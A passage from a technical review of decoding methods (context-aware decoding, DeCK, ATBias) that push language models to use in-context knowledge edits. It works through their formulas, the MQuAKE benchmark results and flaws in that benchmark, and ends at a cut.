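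FLAN-T5, the only one of the four families trained to follow instructions, already gave most of the swapped answers without the adjustment and gained only about 4 points from it. It was also the only family to lose accuracy on the unaltered questions, by 3.0 points in the table and by 1.5 points in its 3-billion-parameter version. Shi and colleagues attributed this to its training, which had included Natural Questions. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues reported far larger losses with the adjustment at the same strength, including a fall from 31.6 to 14.8 percent for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions.

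Shi and colleagues also ran seven sizes of OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and reported that the gain on both conflict sets grew with size. They take this as a sign that larger models rely more on memory. But in their detailed results, the gain on NQ-Swap shrank from 18.1 to 14.3 points between the two largest OPT models. It also shrank slightly between the two GPT-Neo models, though it grew for LLaMA and FLAN-T5. In earlier tests of coherence boosting on LAMBADA, where a model predicts a passage's last word, the best contrast strength fell from 0.6 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 for the largest GPT-3, because larger models already made better use of distant text. The two results are compatible, since LAMBADA passages don't contradict anything the model has memorised.

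Shi and colleagues lowered α to 0.5 for news summaries, where there is usually no deliberate conflict. This value improved results on every dataset on which they varied α, while higher values helped further only on conflicts.

### What should the second pass read?

CAD's memory pass reads the question alone, but a second pass could read something else. Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, give it an irrelevant passage. They run the model three times at each step and combine the logits as

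z_mem + α × (z_ctx − z_irr)

where z_irr comes from the pass with the irrelevant passage. This is the DExperts formula with three prompts in place of three models. It starts from the memory pass instead of subtracting it, because Zhao and colleagues wanted to keep memorised knowledge in play in case the retrieved text was wrong. At α = 1, the fixed strength they used, the terms rearrange to z_ctx + (z_mem − z_irr). The result then differs from ordinary decoding only as far as an irrelevant passage disturbs the model's scores.

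The gains were correspondingly modest, at 0.7 to 2.4 points over ordinary decoding across four large models on a set of conflicts built like NQ-Swap. Zhao and colleagues had to reimplement CAD, which they ran at α = 0.5, and it did worse than ordinary decoding on three of the four models. Their prompts included five worked examples, and ordinary decoding already scored between 47 and 59 percent, so there were fewer errors to correct than with LLaMA, which scored 9.6 percent.

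The choice of irrelevant passage made a small difference. On unaltered Natural Questions, Llama 2 70B scored 56.1 percent with ordinary decoding. A random passage raised the score to 56.7 percent, and a fixed, uninformative text raised it to 58.0. The best result, 58.9, came from the passage whose numerical representation in the retrieval system was furthest from the relevant passage's. Decoding took about three times as long as usual.

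Lee, Park and Lim (2026) point out in *Two Views, Two Strengths* that removing the passage changes two things at once, because it also means removing the instruction to answer from the passage that the prompt normally includes. To separate the two effects, they either swapped in a passage from another question or reversed the instruction, telling the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. Across six models, swapping the passage lowered the log-probability of the model's own answers by a median of 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did. The instruction mattered mainly when the passage conflicted with the model's memory. When they agreed, the instruction's effect fell by 59 percent and the passage's by 31 percent.

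Lee and colleagues then subtracted each kind of pass in turn from the context pass. They used six instruction-tuned models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. The table shows how many points the average score changed compared with ordinary sampling.

| What differs in the subtracted pass | Strength | Passages that contradict memory | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and instruction (CAD) | 1.0 | +7.8 | −2.1 |
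| Passage only | 1.0 | +5.8 | −0.3 |
| Instruction only | 2.0 | +5.8 | 0.0 |
| Each in a separate pass | 0.5 for the passage, 1.0 for the instruction | +7.2 | +0.8 |

CAD gained the most on conflicts but was the only one of the four to lose more than a fraction of a point elsewhere. It lost ground there because the subtraction that exposes a new fact also puts a fact at a disadvantage when memory and the passage agree on it. For example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked in which year the US hockey team won the Olympics, with a passage that gave 1960 among other dates. It answered "1960" under ordinary sampling and "not provided" under CAD. The model could produce 1960 from the question alone, so the passage barely raised its probability and the ratio did not help it. "Not provided" is an unlikely reply to a question without a passage, so its ratio was high.

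On MemoTrap, too, the gain depended on what the second pass contained. Ordinary sampling produced the requested ending 66.0 percent of the time. Subtracting the scores from a pass without the instruction, as CAD does, added 3.1 points. When the second pass kept the instruction but asked for another example's ending, the gain was 6.0 points. Asking for the memorised ending, such as "never", increased the gain to 6.7 points, but that requires knowing in advance what the model has memorised.

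## How does DeCK apply this comparison to edited facts?

Bi and colleagues designed DeCK ("Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge") to overcome stubborn knowledge. They released a preprint in May 2024 and published the method at the ACL conference in July 2025. Like CAD, DeCK subtracts the scores of a memory pass from those of a context pass. Its context is always an edit statement, such as "Assume Tesla's CEO is Jack Ma", so it can also favour the words of that statement directly.

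In the main illustration of DeCK, a model was asked in which country the spouse of the creator of WWE Velocity, a wrestling programme, was born. The prompt added "Assume the creator of WWE is Hoshino Gen." Under ordinary decoding, the model replied that the creator was "Vince McMahon, not Hoshino Gen" and answered "United States". With DeCK, it named Hoshino as the creator, recalled that his spouse is Yui Aragaki and answered "Japan".

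### Choosing one token

DeCK runs both passes for every token of the reply and then takes four steps:

1. It raises the context pass's logits for tokens related to the edit and converts the result into probabilities, p_boost.
2. It applies a plausibility filter, which discards every token less than λ = 0.01 times as probable as the top one.
3. It scores each remaining token y as log p_boost(y) − γ × log p_mem(y), with a contrast strength of γ = 0.2, and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax.
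4. It picks a token and appends it to the text of both passes, as CAD does.

DeCK's filter keeps tokens whose logits are within 4.6 of the highest. This is looser than the original filter in Li and colleagues' contrastive decoding, which kept only tokens within 2.3.

DeCK's γ is on a different scale from CAD's α, because DeCK leaves the weight of the context pass at 1, while CAD raises it to 1 + α. Where the two passes agree exactly, a γ of 0.2 shrinks every gap between token scores by a fifth but keeps the tokens in the same order. Ignoring the boost, a token overtakes the context pass's top token only if the score gap between them is more than 1/γ times as large in the memory pass as in the context pass, which is more than five times as large at γ = 0.2.

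### "English" and "Australia" again

Bi and colleagues published the logits for two failed edits but not DeCK's scores for them. Those logits are enough to work out what the filter and the subtraction would do without the boost.

| Calculated from the published logits | "English" against "French" | "Australia" against "Europe" |
|---|---|---|
| New answer's deficit in the context pass | 0.516 | 4.636 |
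| New answer's probability as a fraction of the old one's | 0.60 | 0.0097 |
| Survives the filter at λ = 0.01 | yes | no |
| New answer's deficit in the memory pass | 7.055 | 13.657 |
| Gain from the subtraction at γ = 0.2 | 1.411 | 2.731 |
| Final position of the new answer | 0.895 ahead | 1.905 behind, even without the filter |

The subtraction alone corrects the French example, making "English" about 2.4 times as probable as "French". "Australia" misses the filter's cut-off by 0.03 logits, and it would still rank below "Europe" if it passed. Without the filter, a γ above 0.34 would put "Australia" ahead. With the filter, no value of γ can help, because "Australia" has already been discarded. DeCK applies the boost before both the filter and the subtraction. Raising "Australia" by 0.03 logits relative to "Europe" would get it past the filter, and raising it by more than 1.9 would also put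 it ahead of "Europe".

Bi and colleagues present the boost mainly as a way to stop the filter from discarding the new fact, but at γ = 0.2 the boost's direct contribution to the score seems more important. A token below the cut-off could win through subtraction alone only if it trailed the leader by more than 23 logits in the memory pass, which would make it ten billion times less probable. The widest gap in the four published cases is 13.7. At γ = 0.5 a gap of 9.2 would be enough, so the filter matters more when the subtraction is stronger.

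### The boost formula

In the ACL version, the boost adds a relevance score s(y) to each logit of the context pass:

boosted logit(y) = a × z_ctx(y) + b × s(y)

s(y) = (highest similarity between y and any token in the edit) × c × log[freq(y) + ε]

Here freq(y) is the number of times the token occurs in the edit, and ε is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The letters a, b and c are scaling factors. (Bi and colleagues write α for both a and c, which leaves it unclear whether one number plays both roles.)

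The frequency weight works differently from what the description of the method suggests. A token that occurs once in the edit gets practically no boost, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. In "The official language of France is English", this applies to "English" as well as to "of" and "is". A token that occurs twice gets a weight of 0.69. A token that never occurs gets the logarithm of ε, which is about −13.8 if ε is one in a million. Multiplying this by the similarity penalises absent words more if they are related to the edit. If "French" had a similarity of 0.7 to some word in the edit, its score would be −9.7, while an unrelated word with a similarity of 0.1 would score −1.4.

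Taken literally, the formula would still favour "English" over "French", but by lowering the score of "French". It would also lower the scores of other related words that the edit does not contain, including words that the rest of the answer may need. Setting ε to 1 would give more sensible weights, 0 for an absent token and 0.69 for one that occurs once, but Bi and colleagues call ε small. They do not report its value, the three scaling factors or the embeddings (numerical representations of tokens) they compared, and they mention cosine similarity only as an example. A reader could not rebuild the boost from the paper alone, though the public code may supply these details.

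The paper also defines a "Knowledge Enhancement Divergence", which the boost is supposed to minimise. It is a weighted form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares the boosted distribution with a target that gives every token in the edit the same high probability and all other tokens a tiny one. However, the boost is a fixed formula, and Bi and colleagues give no procedure for choosing its scaling factors to reduce the divergence. Matching the target exactly would be undesirable anyway, because the model would then be as likely to write "of" as "English" at every position. The weights in the divergence are meant to be non-negative and sum to 1, but the paper sets them equal to s(y), which is zero or negative for most tokens under the printed formula.

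### MQuAKE and the three baselines

Bi and colleagues tested DeCK on invented edits from MQuAKE, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a later audit by a largely different team, describes how the benchmark was built. Its creators took chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, keeping 37 kinds of relation and the most common entities. GPT-3.5 then wrote three versions of the question for each chain, and a model passes if it answers any of them correctly.

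To save computation, most researchers use a sample of 3,000 cases called MQuAKE-3K. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) derived two more sets in *DeepEdit*. MQuAKE-2002 keeps the 2,002 cases in the sample whose answers do not clash with edits from other cases. MQuAKE-Hard has 429 other questions, each with a chain of four edited facts.

DeCK changes only the decoding, so it needs a prompting method to supply the edits. Bi and colleagues combined it with two:

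- IKE puts the new fact in the prompt along with worked examples of edits. Their version used multi-hop examples and had the model write out its reasoning.
- MeLLo has the model split the question into subquestions and answer them in turn. After each answer, it retrieves the most similar edit from a store. If the edit contradicts the answer, the model adopts the edit and continues from there.

They also compared the results with those of ROME, which locates the feed-forward layers that store a fact and edits their weights to insert the new one. They did not compare DeCK with CAD or any other contrastive method.

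### Results with only the relevant edits

In the main experiment, the prompt contained only the edits for that question, so the model did not have to search for them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for IKE, first with ordinary decoding and then with DeCK.

| Model | MQuAKE-3K | MQuAKE-2002 | MQuAKE-Hard | ROME on MQuAKE-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.4 → 91.3 | 85.1 → 89.4 | 88.9 → 98.6 | 15.7 |
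| Llama-2-13B-chat | 63.8 → 84.6 | 64.1 → 84.4 | 55.2 → 89.7 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 31.6 → 54.7 | 32.5 → 55.9 | 14.3 → 45.7 | 12.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.1 → 46.7 | 35.6 → 48.5 | 15.6 → 19.2 | 26.3 |

DeCK improved every score. The abstract's "up to 219%" improvement refers to Llama 3's rise from 14.3 to 45.7 percent on MQuAKE-Hard. The same model's relative gain on MQuAKE-3K was 73 percent. The largest gain in percentage points was 34.5, by Llama-2-13B on MQuAKE-Hard, but this was a relative gain of only 63 percent because the model started from a higher score.

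A relative gain on four-step questions can also make the improvement at each step look larger than it is. If the four steps were independent and equally likely to succeed, Llama 3's success rate per step would only have to rise from about 62 to 82 percent to produce the published gain.

MQuAKE-Hard is also an unusually favourable test for a method that suppresses memory. Each question depends on four facts, all of them edited and stated in the prompt, so the model needs no memorised facts. Questions in MQuAKE-3K involve three facts on average, two of them edited, so the model typically has to recall one. As expected, DeCK's gains for the three Llama models were larger on MQuAKE-Hard than on MQuAKE-3K. Mistral's gain was smaller, at 3.6 points against 12.6, and 3.6 points is only about 15 of the 429 questions. Bi and colleagues write that IKE with DeCK was consistently the best method, but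 ROME beat it by 7 points with Mistral on MQuAKE-Hard.

They also built two "Stubborn" sets of MQuAKE-3K cases for each Llama 2 model. One set contains cases in which IKE had failed on more than a third of repeated attempts with different questions, and the other contains cases in which it had failed on more than two thirds.

| Model | IKE had failed on | ROME | IKE | IKE with DeCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
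| Llama-2-7B-chat | more than 33% of attempts | 17.7 | 56.4 | 72.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | more than 67% | 19.3 | 37.8 | 55.9 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | more than 33% | 42.5 | 38.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | more than 67% | 40.2 | 29.4 | 48.5 |

DeCK added between 16 and 31 points, which is fairly good evidence that it helps with the cases that prompting alone handles worst, although some of these failures may have come from faulty reasoning rather than a memorised fact that the edit didn't override. The comparison between IKE and ROME is less informative because Bi and colleagues chose cases where IKE had failed.

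Another analysis measured the rank of the new answer's token. When IKE alone ranked it second, DeCK moved it to an average rank of 1.6 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.4 in the larger one. A token in second place can rise by only one place, so it must have reached the top in at least 40 and 60 percent of these cases respectively. Tokens that had ranked between 51st and 100th rose to an average of about 6th or 5th, but greedy decoding would still not choose most of them.

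### Results with all the edits in one store

A working system would have to store many edits and find the right one for each question. When Bi and colleagues stored all of a test set's edits together, DeCK barely improved IKE. They ran this experiment only on the two Llama 2 models.

| Model and prompting method | MQuAKE-3K | MQuAKE-2002 | MQuAKE-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, IKE | 20.7 → 22.4 | 20.6 → 20.4 | 2.3 → 3.8 |
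| Llama-2-13B-chat, IKE | 19.4 → 20.6 | 18.8 → 18.4 | 2.7 → 3.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, MeLLo | 32.6 → 43.1 | 40.8 → 45.8 | 5.1 → 5.8 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, MeLLo | 33.4 → 36.8 | 35.9 → 38.2 | 3.9 → 6.2 |

IKE's scores changed by −0.4 to +1.7 points. Bi and colleagues suggest that IKE's low accuracy in this setting limited what DeCK could add. The most likely reason is that the prompt often lacked the right edit, in which case DeCK could only strengthen an irrelevant one. MeLLo, which searches again after each subquestion, improved in all six comparisons.

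An example from Wang and colleagues shows how a search can fail. One edit said that George Orwell died in Bucharest, another said that Bucharest is in North America, and the question asked on which continent the writer of *1984* died. Using MeLLo, an OpenAI model generated a subquestion about the continent on which Orwell died and answered "Europe". The search returned the edit about his death in Bucharest, which did not seem to contradict "Europe", so the model kept that answer. It never retrieved the edit about Bucharest's continent, and adjusting the logits cannot favour a fact that is missing from the prompt.

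The baseline scores are uncertain. For the same Llama-2-7B-chat model with all the MQuAKE-3K edits stored, Wang and colleagues reported 6.2 percent for IKE and 10.8 percent for MeLLo, about a third of the scores in the DeCK paper. The difference for MeLLo, 21.8 points, is twice DeCK's biggest gain in this experiment. Details such as the prompts and the retrieval system probably explain the difference, so comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons between papers.

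### How much each part contributes

Bi and colleagues varied the contrast strength on MQuAKE-3K, again with only the relevant edits in the prompt.

| Model | IKE alone | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.2 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.4 | 88.7 | 91.3 | 80.2 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 63.8 | 76.1 | 84.6 | 48.5 |

At γ = 0.5, both models did worse than without DeCK, and the larger one scored 36 points below its best setting. Bi and colleagues attribute the fall to strong subtraction, which amplifies the probability of unreasonable tokens. The arithmetic is consistent with this explanation. At this setting, the leading word in the context pass loses its place to any rival that survives the filter and whose gap behind it is more than twice as large in the memory pass as in the context pass, instead of five times as large. This can happen at any word in the reply, including words unrelated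 to the edit.

Three values of γ are too few to locate the best setting. The scores at 0.2 are also identical to the main results, and the paper describes no separate set of questions for choosing γ. If Bi and colleagues chose it on the test questions, the main results are somewhat inflated, and anyone applying DeCK to a new model would have to find a good value again.

Removing the boost lowered scores less. Without it, DeCK on Llama-2-7B-chat scored 89.1 percent on MQuAKE-3K, 87.3 on MQuAKE-2002 and 94.7 on MQuAKE-Hard. Adding the boost raised these scores by 2.2, 2.1 and 3.9 points. The subtraction therefore accounts for between half and two thirds of DeCK's total gain over IKE on this model. The test did not cover the 13-billion-parameter model, where DeCK's total gain was much larger.

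### Errors in the benchmark

Wang and colleagues found that edits from other cases had made 998 of the 3,000 answers in MQuAKE-3K wrong. Each case has its own edits, and its reference answer assumes that all other facts are unchanged. When all the edits are stored together, another case may have changed one of those facts. A few edits contradict each other directly. For example, one case makes Nintendo the producer of the Ford Mustang, while two others make Fiat the producer.

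The number of broken answers grows with the number of cases in the store. Zhong, Lu and colleagues counted none with one case, 14 with 100, 265 with 1,000 and 998 with all 3,000. DeCK's main results are free of this error because the prompt contained the edits of only one case. The ablations share scores with the main results, so they presumably used the same setting. Among the results with a shared store, the error affects only the MQuAKE-3K column, since the other two sets have no such conflicts. That column contains DeCK's largest gain for MeLLo, 10.5 points on the smaller model, compared with 5.0 on MQuAKE-2002.

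A different error also affects the main results. In 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three versions of the question leave out part of the chain. For example, one case was meant to ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but its questions ask only about Mohler's own religion. A model that reads such a question correctly is likely to be marked wrong. MQuAKE-2002, which removes conflicting cases, still contains such questions.

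If 672 questions are incomplete, only about 78 percent are complete, yet Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.4 percent with IKE and 91.3 percent with DeCK. Unless the 1,000 cases Bi and colleagues used happened to avoid the incomplete questions, the model must have given the expected answer to many of them. It could do so by following the edits from one to the next, because the prompt contained no irrelevant edits. High scores in this setting may therefore partly reflect a tendency to use whatever is in the prompt, which DeCK increases, as well as an ability to understand the question.

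Bi and colleagues tested only counterfactual edits and did not use the part of MQuAKE that covers real changes. An invented edit often contradicts a fact that the model has memorised well, which produces a large contrast between the two passes. After a real change, the model's memory of the old fact may be weaker, or the new fact may already be in its training data, so the contrast could be smaller. The four models tested date from 2023 and 2024, whereas several leading models of 2026 rarely reject a single clear correction.

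### Later tests by other groups

Three comparisons by other researchers omit DeCK, although it would have been a natural candidate. Zhong, Lu and colleagues retested eight editing methods, including IKE, MeLLo and ROME, on a corrected MQuAKE. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* compared seven earlier methods, and Jiang and colleagues compared CAD with three adaptive variants. Bi's own *Adaptive Token Biaser* does include DeCK, but that is not an independent test. The evidence on the benchmark is not fully independent either, since Yiwei Wang is an author of the DeCK paper, *DeepEdit* and the audit.

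The closest thing to an outside check on DeCK is a test of a similar method, LightEdit, in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026). LightEdit uses a trained selector to decide whether a retrieved edit is relevant to the question, and it also subtracts memorised scores. To get those scores, it asks the model directly about the edit's subject and relation instead of repeating the user's question. It adjusts only the first token of the answer. Jung, Lee and Lim tested it on Llama-3.1-8B after 1,000 edits, using three benchmarks that did not include MQuAKE.

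Their best contrast strength was also 0.2. On ZSRE, a set of factual questions, subtraction at that strength raised accuracy on edited facts from 89.8 to 95.4 percent, but at 0.5 accuracy fell to 86.9 percent. Average scores on all three benchmarks were lower at 0.5 than with no subtraction. Bi and colleagues saw the same pattern with γ, although the two formulas are not identical.

Jung and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on selecting the right edit. Without the selector, the subtraction slightly lowered accuracy on edited facts, from 90.2 to 89.0 percent, which fits DeCK's poor results for IKE with a shared store. When they adjusted every token, as DeCK does, instead of only the first, accuracy dropped from 95.4 to 84.8 percent, below the 89.8 percent they got without subtraction.

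## Can the adjustment be limited to the names involved in a change?

Adaptive Token Biaser (ATBias), which Bi and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference in November 2024, is a form of entity biasing that needs no memory pass while the model is answering. If the edit makes Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, ATBias raises the scores of "Richard" and "Dawkins" and lowers those of "Stephen" and "King". "United Kingdom" matches neither name, so the model can still recall it from memory when giving the author's nationality.

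### From an edit to two lists of names

The first two of the method's five steps prepare the edit, and the other three run for every token of the reply:

1. ATBias blanks out the new name, which leaves "The author _ wrote *Misery*", and has the model fill the gap. The model should supply the memorised fact, "The author Stephen King wrote *Misery*".
2. It extracts the names from both statements and splits them into words.
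3. It keeps only the candidate tokens that rank in the top ten and are at least 0.0005 times as probable as the top one.
4. It turns each remaining token into text and compares its letter pairs with those of the listed names.
5. It raises the tokens that match a new name, lowers those that match an old one and picks the next token.

Because the first two steps don't depend on the user's question, a system can run them when an edit enters its store and save both lists of names. Bi and colleagues call this knowledge caching. The old names in the cache are specific to one model, because another model may have memorised something different. The cache is unnecessary with MeLLo, because ATBias can take the old name from the model's own answer to each subquestion. Bi and colleagues do not report how often the model fills the blank with the name it would otherwise have given.

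Step 4 is needed because a token may be only part of a name. The similarity between a token and a name is the number of adjacent letter pairs they share, divided by the number of different pairs in the two combined. "Dawkins" has six pairs (Da, aw, wk, ki, in, ns). "Daw" has two of them, so it scores 1/3, and "kins" has three, so it scores 1/2. The printed algorithm also requires the token's text to occur inside the name. Without that condition, "walking" would score 0.2, because it shares "ki" and "in" with "Dawkins".

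### How far a match rises

The formula adds to or subtracts from a token's probability p(y):

new score(y) = p(y) + 25 × m × sim(y, new name) − 1 × m × sim(y, old name)

Here m is the average probability of the tokens that passed the filter, and sim is the similarity. The published settings are 25 for the bonus and 1 for the penalty. Suppose ten tokens remain and their probabilities add up to 1, so that m is 0.1. A token that fully matches a new name gains 25 × 0.1 = 2.5. Since no token can start with a probability above 1, the matching token ends up with a higher score than any token that matches nothing, even if its own probability was very low. If fewer than ten tokens remain, m is larger and so is the bonus.

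If "Stephen" has a probability of 0.50 at some step and "Richard" has 0.30, the adjustment lowers "Stephen" to 0.40 and raises "Richard" to 2.80. Raising "Richard" by just over 0.20 would have been enough on its own to put it ahead. Dividing the scores by their sum converts them back into probabilities and gives "Richard" 82 percent, so the new name would usually be chosen even with random sampling.

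A token that matches only part of a name gains less. With ten tokens left, a token with a similarity of 0.4 always beats any unmatched token. "Daw" has a similarity of one third, so it gains 0.83 and could still lose to a word with a probability above about 0.9. This gives names that fit in one token an advantage over names that are split into several. If the prompt contains edits about both Dawkins and Canada, "Canada" would gain 2.5 wherever it passed the filter and would beat "Daw" even where "Daw" had a probability close to 1.

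The ATBias filter therefore largely determines the outcome. It is looser than DeCK's, keeping tokens up to 7.6 logits behind the top-scoring token rather than 4.6. After the failed edit, "Australia" ranked third, 4.6 logits behind "Europe". It would have passed the ATBias filter and then received the highest score.

Bi and colleagues describe the adjustment as a bias on logits but define the symbol in the formula as a probability, so it is unclear which the published experiments used. With logits averaging 15, the bonus for a full match would be 375 and the penalty 15. A fully matching new name wins under either reading, but the penalty is much stronger with logits.

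### Words that match by accident

Bi and colleagues do not test for false matches. The table below applies their formula to some tokens that might appear in a reply about *Misery*, again with ten tokens left and an average probability of 0.1.

| Token | Name it matches | Shared letter pairs | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard | Richard (new) | 6 of 6 | +2.50 |
| kins | Dawkins (new) | 3 of 6 | +1.25 |
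| hard | Richard (new) | 3 of 6 | +1.25 |
| Daw | Dawkins (new) | 2 of 6 | +0.83 |
| in | Dawkins (new) and King (old) | 1 of 6 and 1 of 3 | +0.38 |
| he | Stephen (old) | 1 of 6 | −0.02 |
| King | King (old) | 3 of 3 | −0.10 |

"Hard" would win wherever it passed the filter. "In" gains less but is a far more common word. Suppose the reply has reached "This city is", with "not" at 45 percent and "in" at 10 percent. The bonus raises the score for "in" to 0.48, ahead of "not", so the sentence asserts something it should have denied.

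Whether "in" matches depends on how the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, handles spaces. Tokenisers usually make the space before a word part of its token, and *SentencePiece* (2018) describes one that writes this space as a special symbol. A vocabulary can therefore hold the same word twice, with and without a leading space, as *Say Anything but This* (2026) points out. The model has separate tokens for the preposition " in" and the fragment "in", but ATBias compares their text. If the tokeniser drops a leading space when it decodes a token on its own, as Llama 2's does, the preposition has the same text as the fragment and gets the bonus.

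*Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (Geng, Gambhir and colleagues, 2024) shows that GPT-2's tokeniser keeps the space before a word. This would prevent the false match, because " in" does not occur inside "Dawkins". But " Richard" does not occur inside "Richard" either, so the correct name would lose its bonus. Storing each name with a space in front would solve both problems, since " Richard" would match itself, "kins" would still match the end of " Dawkins", and " in" would match nothing.

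Spaces cannot help with a name that is also an ordinary word. For example, the reverse edit would make Stephen King the author of Dawkins's book *The Selfish Gene*, and a question might then concern the head of state of the author's country, the United States. After "The head of state is the", "President" might have a probability of 90 percent and "King" 0.1 percent. "King" is within the filter's limit of 1 in 2,000, so if it also ranks in the top ten, the formula wrongly selects it over "President". The word ending "-ing" would have a similarity of two thirds to "King" and would also score higher than any unmatched token.

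No count of such errors exists for ATBias, but research on speech recognition, where systems also raise the scores of listed names, has measured them. *LOGIC* (Wang, Xue and Li, 2026) reports how often its method inserts a name by mistake. Across 11 locales, the method cut word errors in names by an average of 9 percent in relative terms, while the false alarm rate rose by 0.3 percent. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* describes a similar weakness in editors that attach an extra module to a model. These editors can apply an edit to an unrelated prompt because the prompt shares words with it.

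### When the old name is still right

An edit to one fact leaves other facts about the same people unchanged. Suppose a user asks for the nationality of the author of *Misery* and who wrote *The Shining*. The second answer is still Stephen King, but ATBias lowers the score of his name throughout the reply. In the probability version of the formula, the penalty alone would rarely matter. With ten tokens left, "Stephen" would drop from 0.97 to 0.87 and still have the highest score.

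The bonus is the greater danger. "Richard" appears in the prompt, so it may have a probability of 0.1 percent at this step, which is enough to pass the filter. If the token also ranks in the top ten, the bonus makes the model name Dawkins as the author of *The Shining* as well. DeCK's filter would have discarded "Richard" here, unless DeCK's own boost had first made the name about ten times as probable.

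MeLLo can produce the same conflict when its search returns an irrelevant edit. In a sample prompt from Bi and colleagues, one subquestion is who Ivanka Trump's spouse is. The model correctly answers Jared Kushner, but the search returns an edit about David Cameron's marriage to Samantha Cameron. MeLLo then has the model state that the edit does not contradict its answer. Bi and colleagues do not say whether ATBias adjusts the scores only after this statement. If it doesn't, it penalises "Jared" and "Kushner", which are correct, and rewards "Samantha" and "Cameron".

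### Results against DeCK

Bi and colleagues tested ATBias on the same MQuAKE sets as DeCK. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with each method, DeCK first. IKE received only the relevant edits, while MeLLo searched a store of all the edits.

| Model and prompting method | MQuAKE-3K | MQuAKE-2002 | MQuAKE-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, IKE | 91.3 → 93.1 | 89.4 → 92.3 | 98.6 → 98.8 |
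| Llama-2-13B-chat, IKE | 84.6 → 89.7 | 84.4 → 87.6 | 89.7 → 91.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, IKE | 46.7 → 47.6 | 48.5 → 48.7 | 19.2 → 22.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, MeLLo | 43.1 → 54.3 | 45.8 → 48.9 | 5.8 → 6.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, MeLLo | 36.8 → 48.7 | 38.2 → 43.6 | 6.2 → 6.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, MeLLo | 21.3 → 24.7 | 22.9 → 25.4 | 2.6 → 3.1 |

ATBias scored higher in all 18 comparisons, though some gains were tiny. One rise, from 98.6 to 98.8 percent, amounts to one question out of 429. The abstract's "32.3%" is the relative improvement from 36.8 to 48.7 percent with MeLLo on the 13-billion-parameter model, a gain of 11.9 points. That result comes from MQuAKE-3K with a shared store, where many reference answers are wrong. On MQuAKE-2002, the same model gained 5.4 points.

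On the "Stubborn" sets, ATBias beat DeCK by 1.5 to 8.0 points. It also did slightly better on CounterFact, a set of single-step edits on which prompting alone already scored 98.4 and 93.8 percent with the two Llama models. Bi and colleagues left out Llama 3, the model on which DeCK achieved its "219%" improvement. With Mistral on MQuAKE-Hard, ATBias scored 22.6 percent, still below ROME's 26.3 percent.

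Bi and colleagues credit the improvement to leaving most tokens unadjusted, which should help most in long procedures like MeLLo's. The larger gains with MeLLo on the two Llama models are consistent with this. But ATBias also adjusts scores much more strongly than DeCK does, and it uses the old name explicitly. The experiments do not test these differences separately, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from adjusting fewer tokens.

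### Removing the penalty or a filter

Bi and colleagues also changed one setting at a time, using IKE on MQuAKE-3K.

| Setting | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-2-13B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| IKE without ATBias | 85.4 | 63.8 |
| ATBias with the published settings | 93.1 | 89.7 |
| No penalty for old names | 85.9 | 70.2 |
| Penalty of 2 instead of 1 | 88.6 | 83.2 |
| Bonus of 20 instead of 25 | 90.5 | 86.6 |
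| Bonus of 30 instead of 25 | 92.7 | 88.9 |
| Probability filter only | 90.2 | 81.9 |
| Top-ten filter only | 81.5 | 72.4 |

Without the penalty, ATBias improved on plain prompting by only 0.5 points on the smaller model and did worse than DeCK on both models. This is surprising because a full match beats every unmatched token with or without a penalty. The penalty probably matters when the new name has not passed the filter. Lowering the score of "Stephen" then lets the model choose another word, perhaps "the", and the reply can still reach Dawkins as "the biologist Richard Dawkins". A penalty of 15 logits would do this nearly every time, but one of about a tenth of the total probability seldom would. The result suggests that the experiments applied the formula to logits. Doubling the penalty also lowered both scores, which Bi and colleagues attribute to tokens that match an old name by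 mistake.

The filters also affect false matches. With only the top-ten rule, ten tokens remain at every step, even when nine are absurd, and any token that resembles a new name gets the bonus. Under this rule, the smaller model was less accurate than with prompting alone. A lower probability threshold discards fewer tokens, yet Bi and colleagues take the success of a low threshold as a sign that their filter is strict.

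The main results use the best value from each comparison, so they may be somewhat inflated, as with DeCK.

### Speed

ATBias runs the model once per token, so it takes about as long as ordinary decoding. Bi and colleagues measured the following times per token.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DeCK | ATBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 36.0 ms | 70.0 ms (1.94 times) | 36.2 ms (1.01 times) |
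| Llama-2-13B-chat | 51.4 ms | 94.1 ms (1.83 times) | 49.1 ms (0.95 times) |

The paper attributes the faster time on the larger model to the filter. But the model has already computed every logit by the time the filter runs, so the 5 percent difference is more likely measurement noise. The times also exclude filling in the blanks, which happens once per edit.

The DeCK preprint, also by Bi and colleagues, put DeCK's latency at about 1.6 times that of ordinary decoding. Neither paper explains the difference. One possible reason is that a program can process both passes as a batch, which is usually faster than running them one after the other.

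### Selecting tokens without matching names

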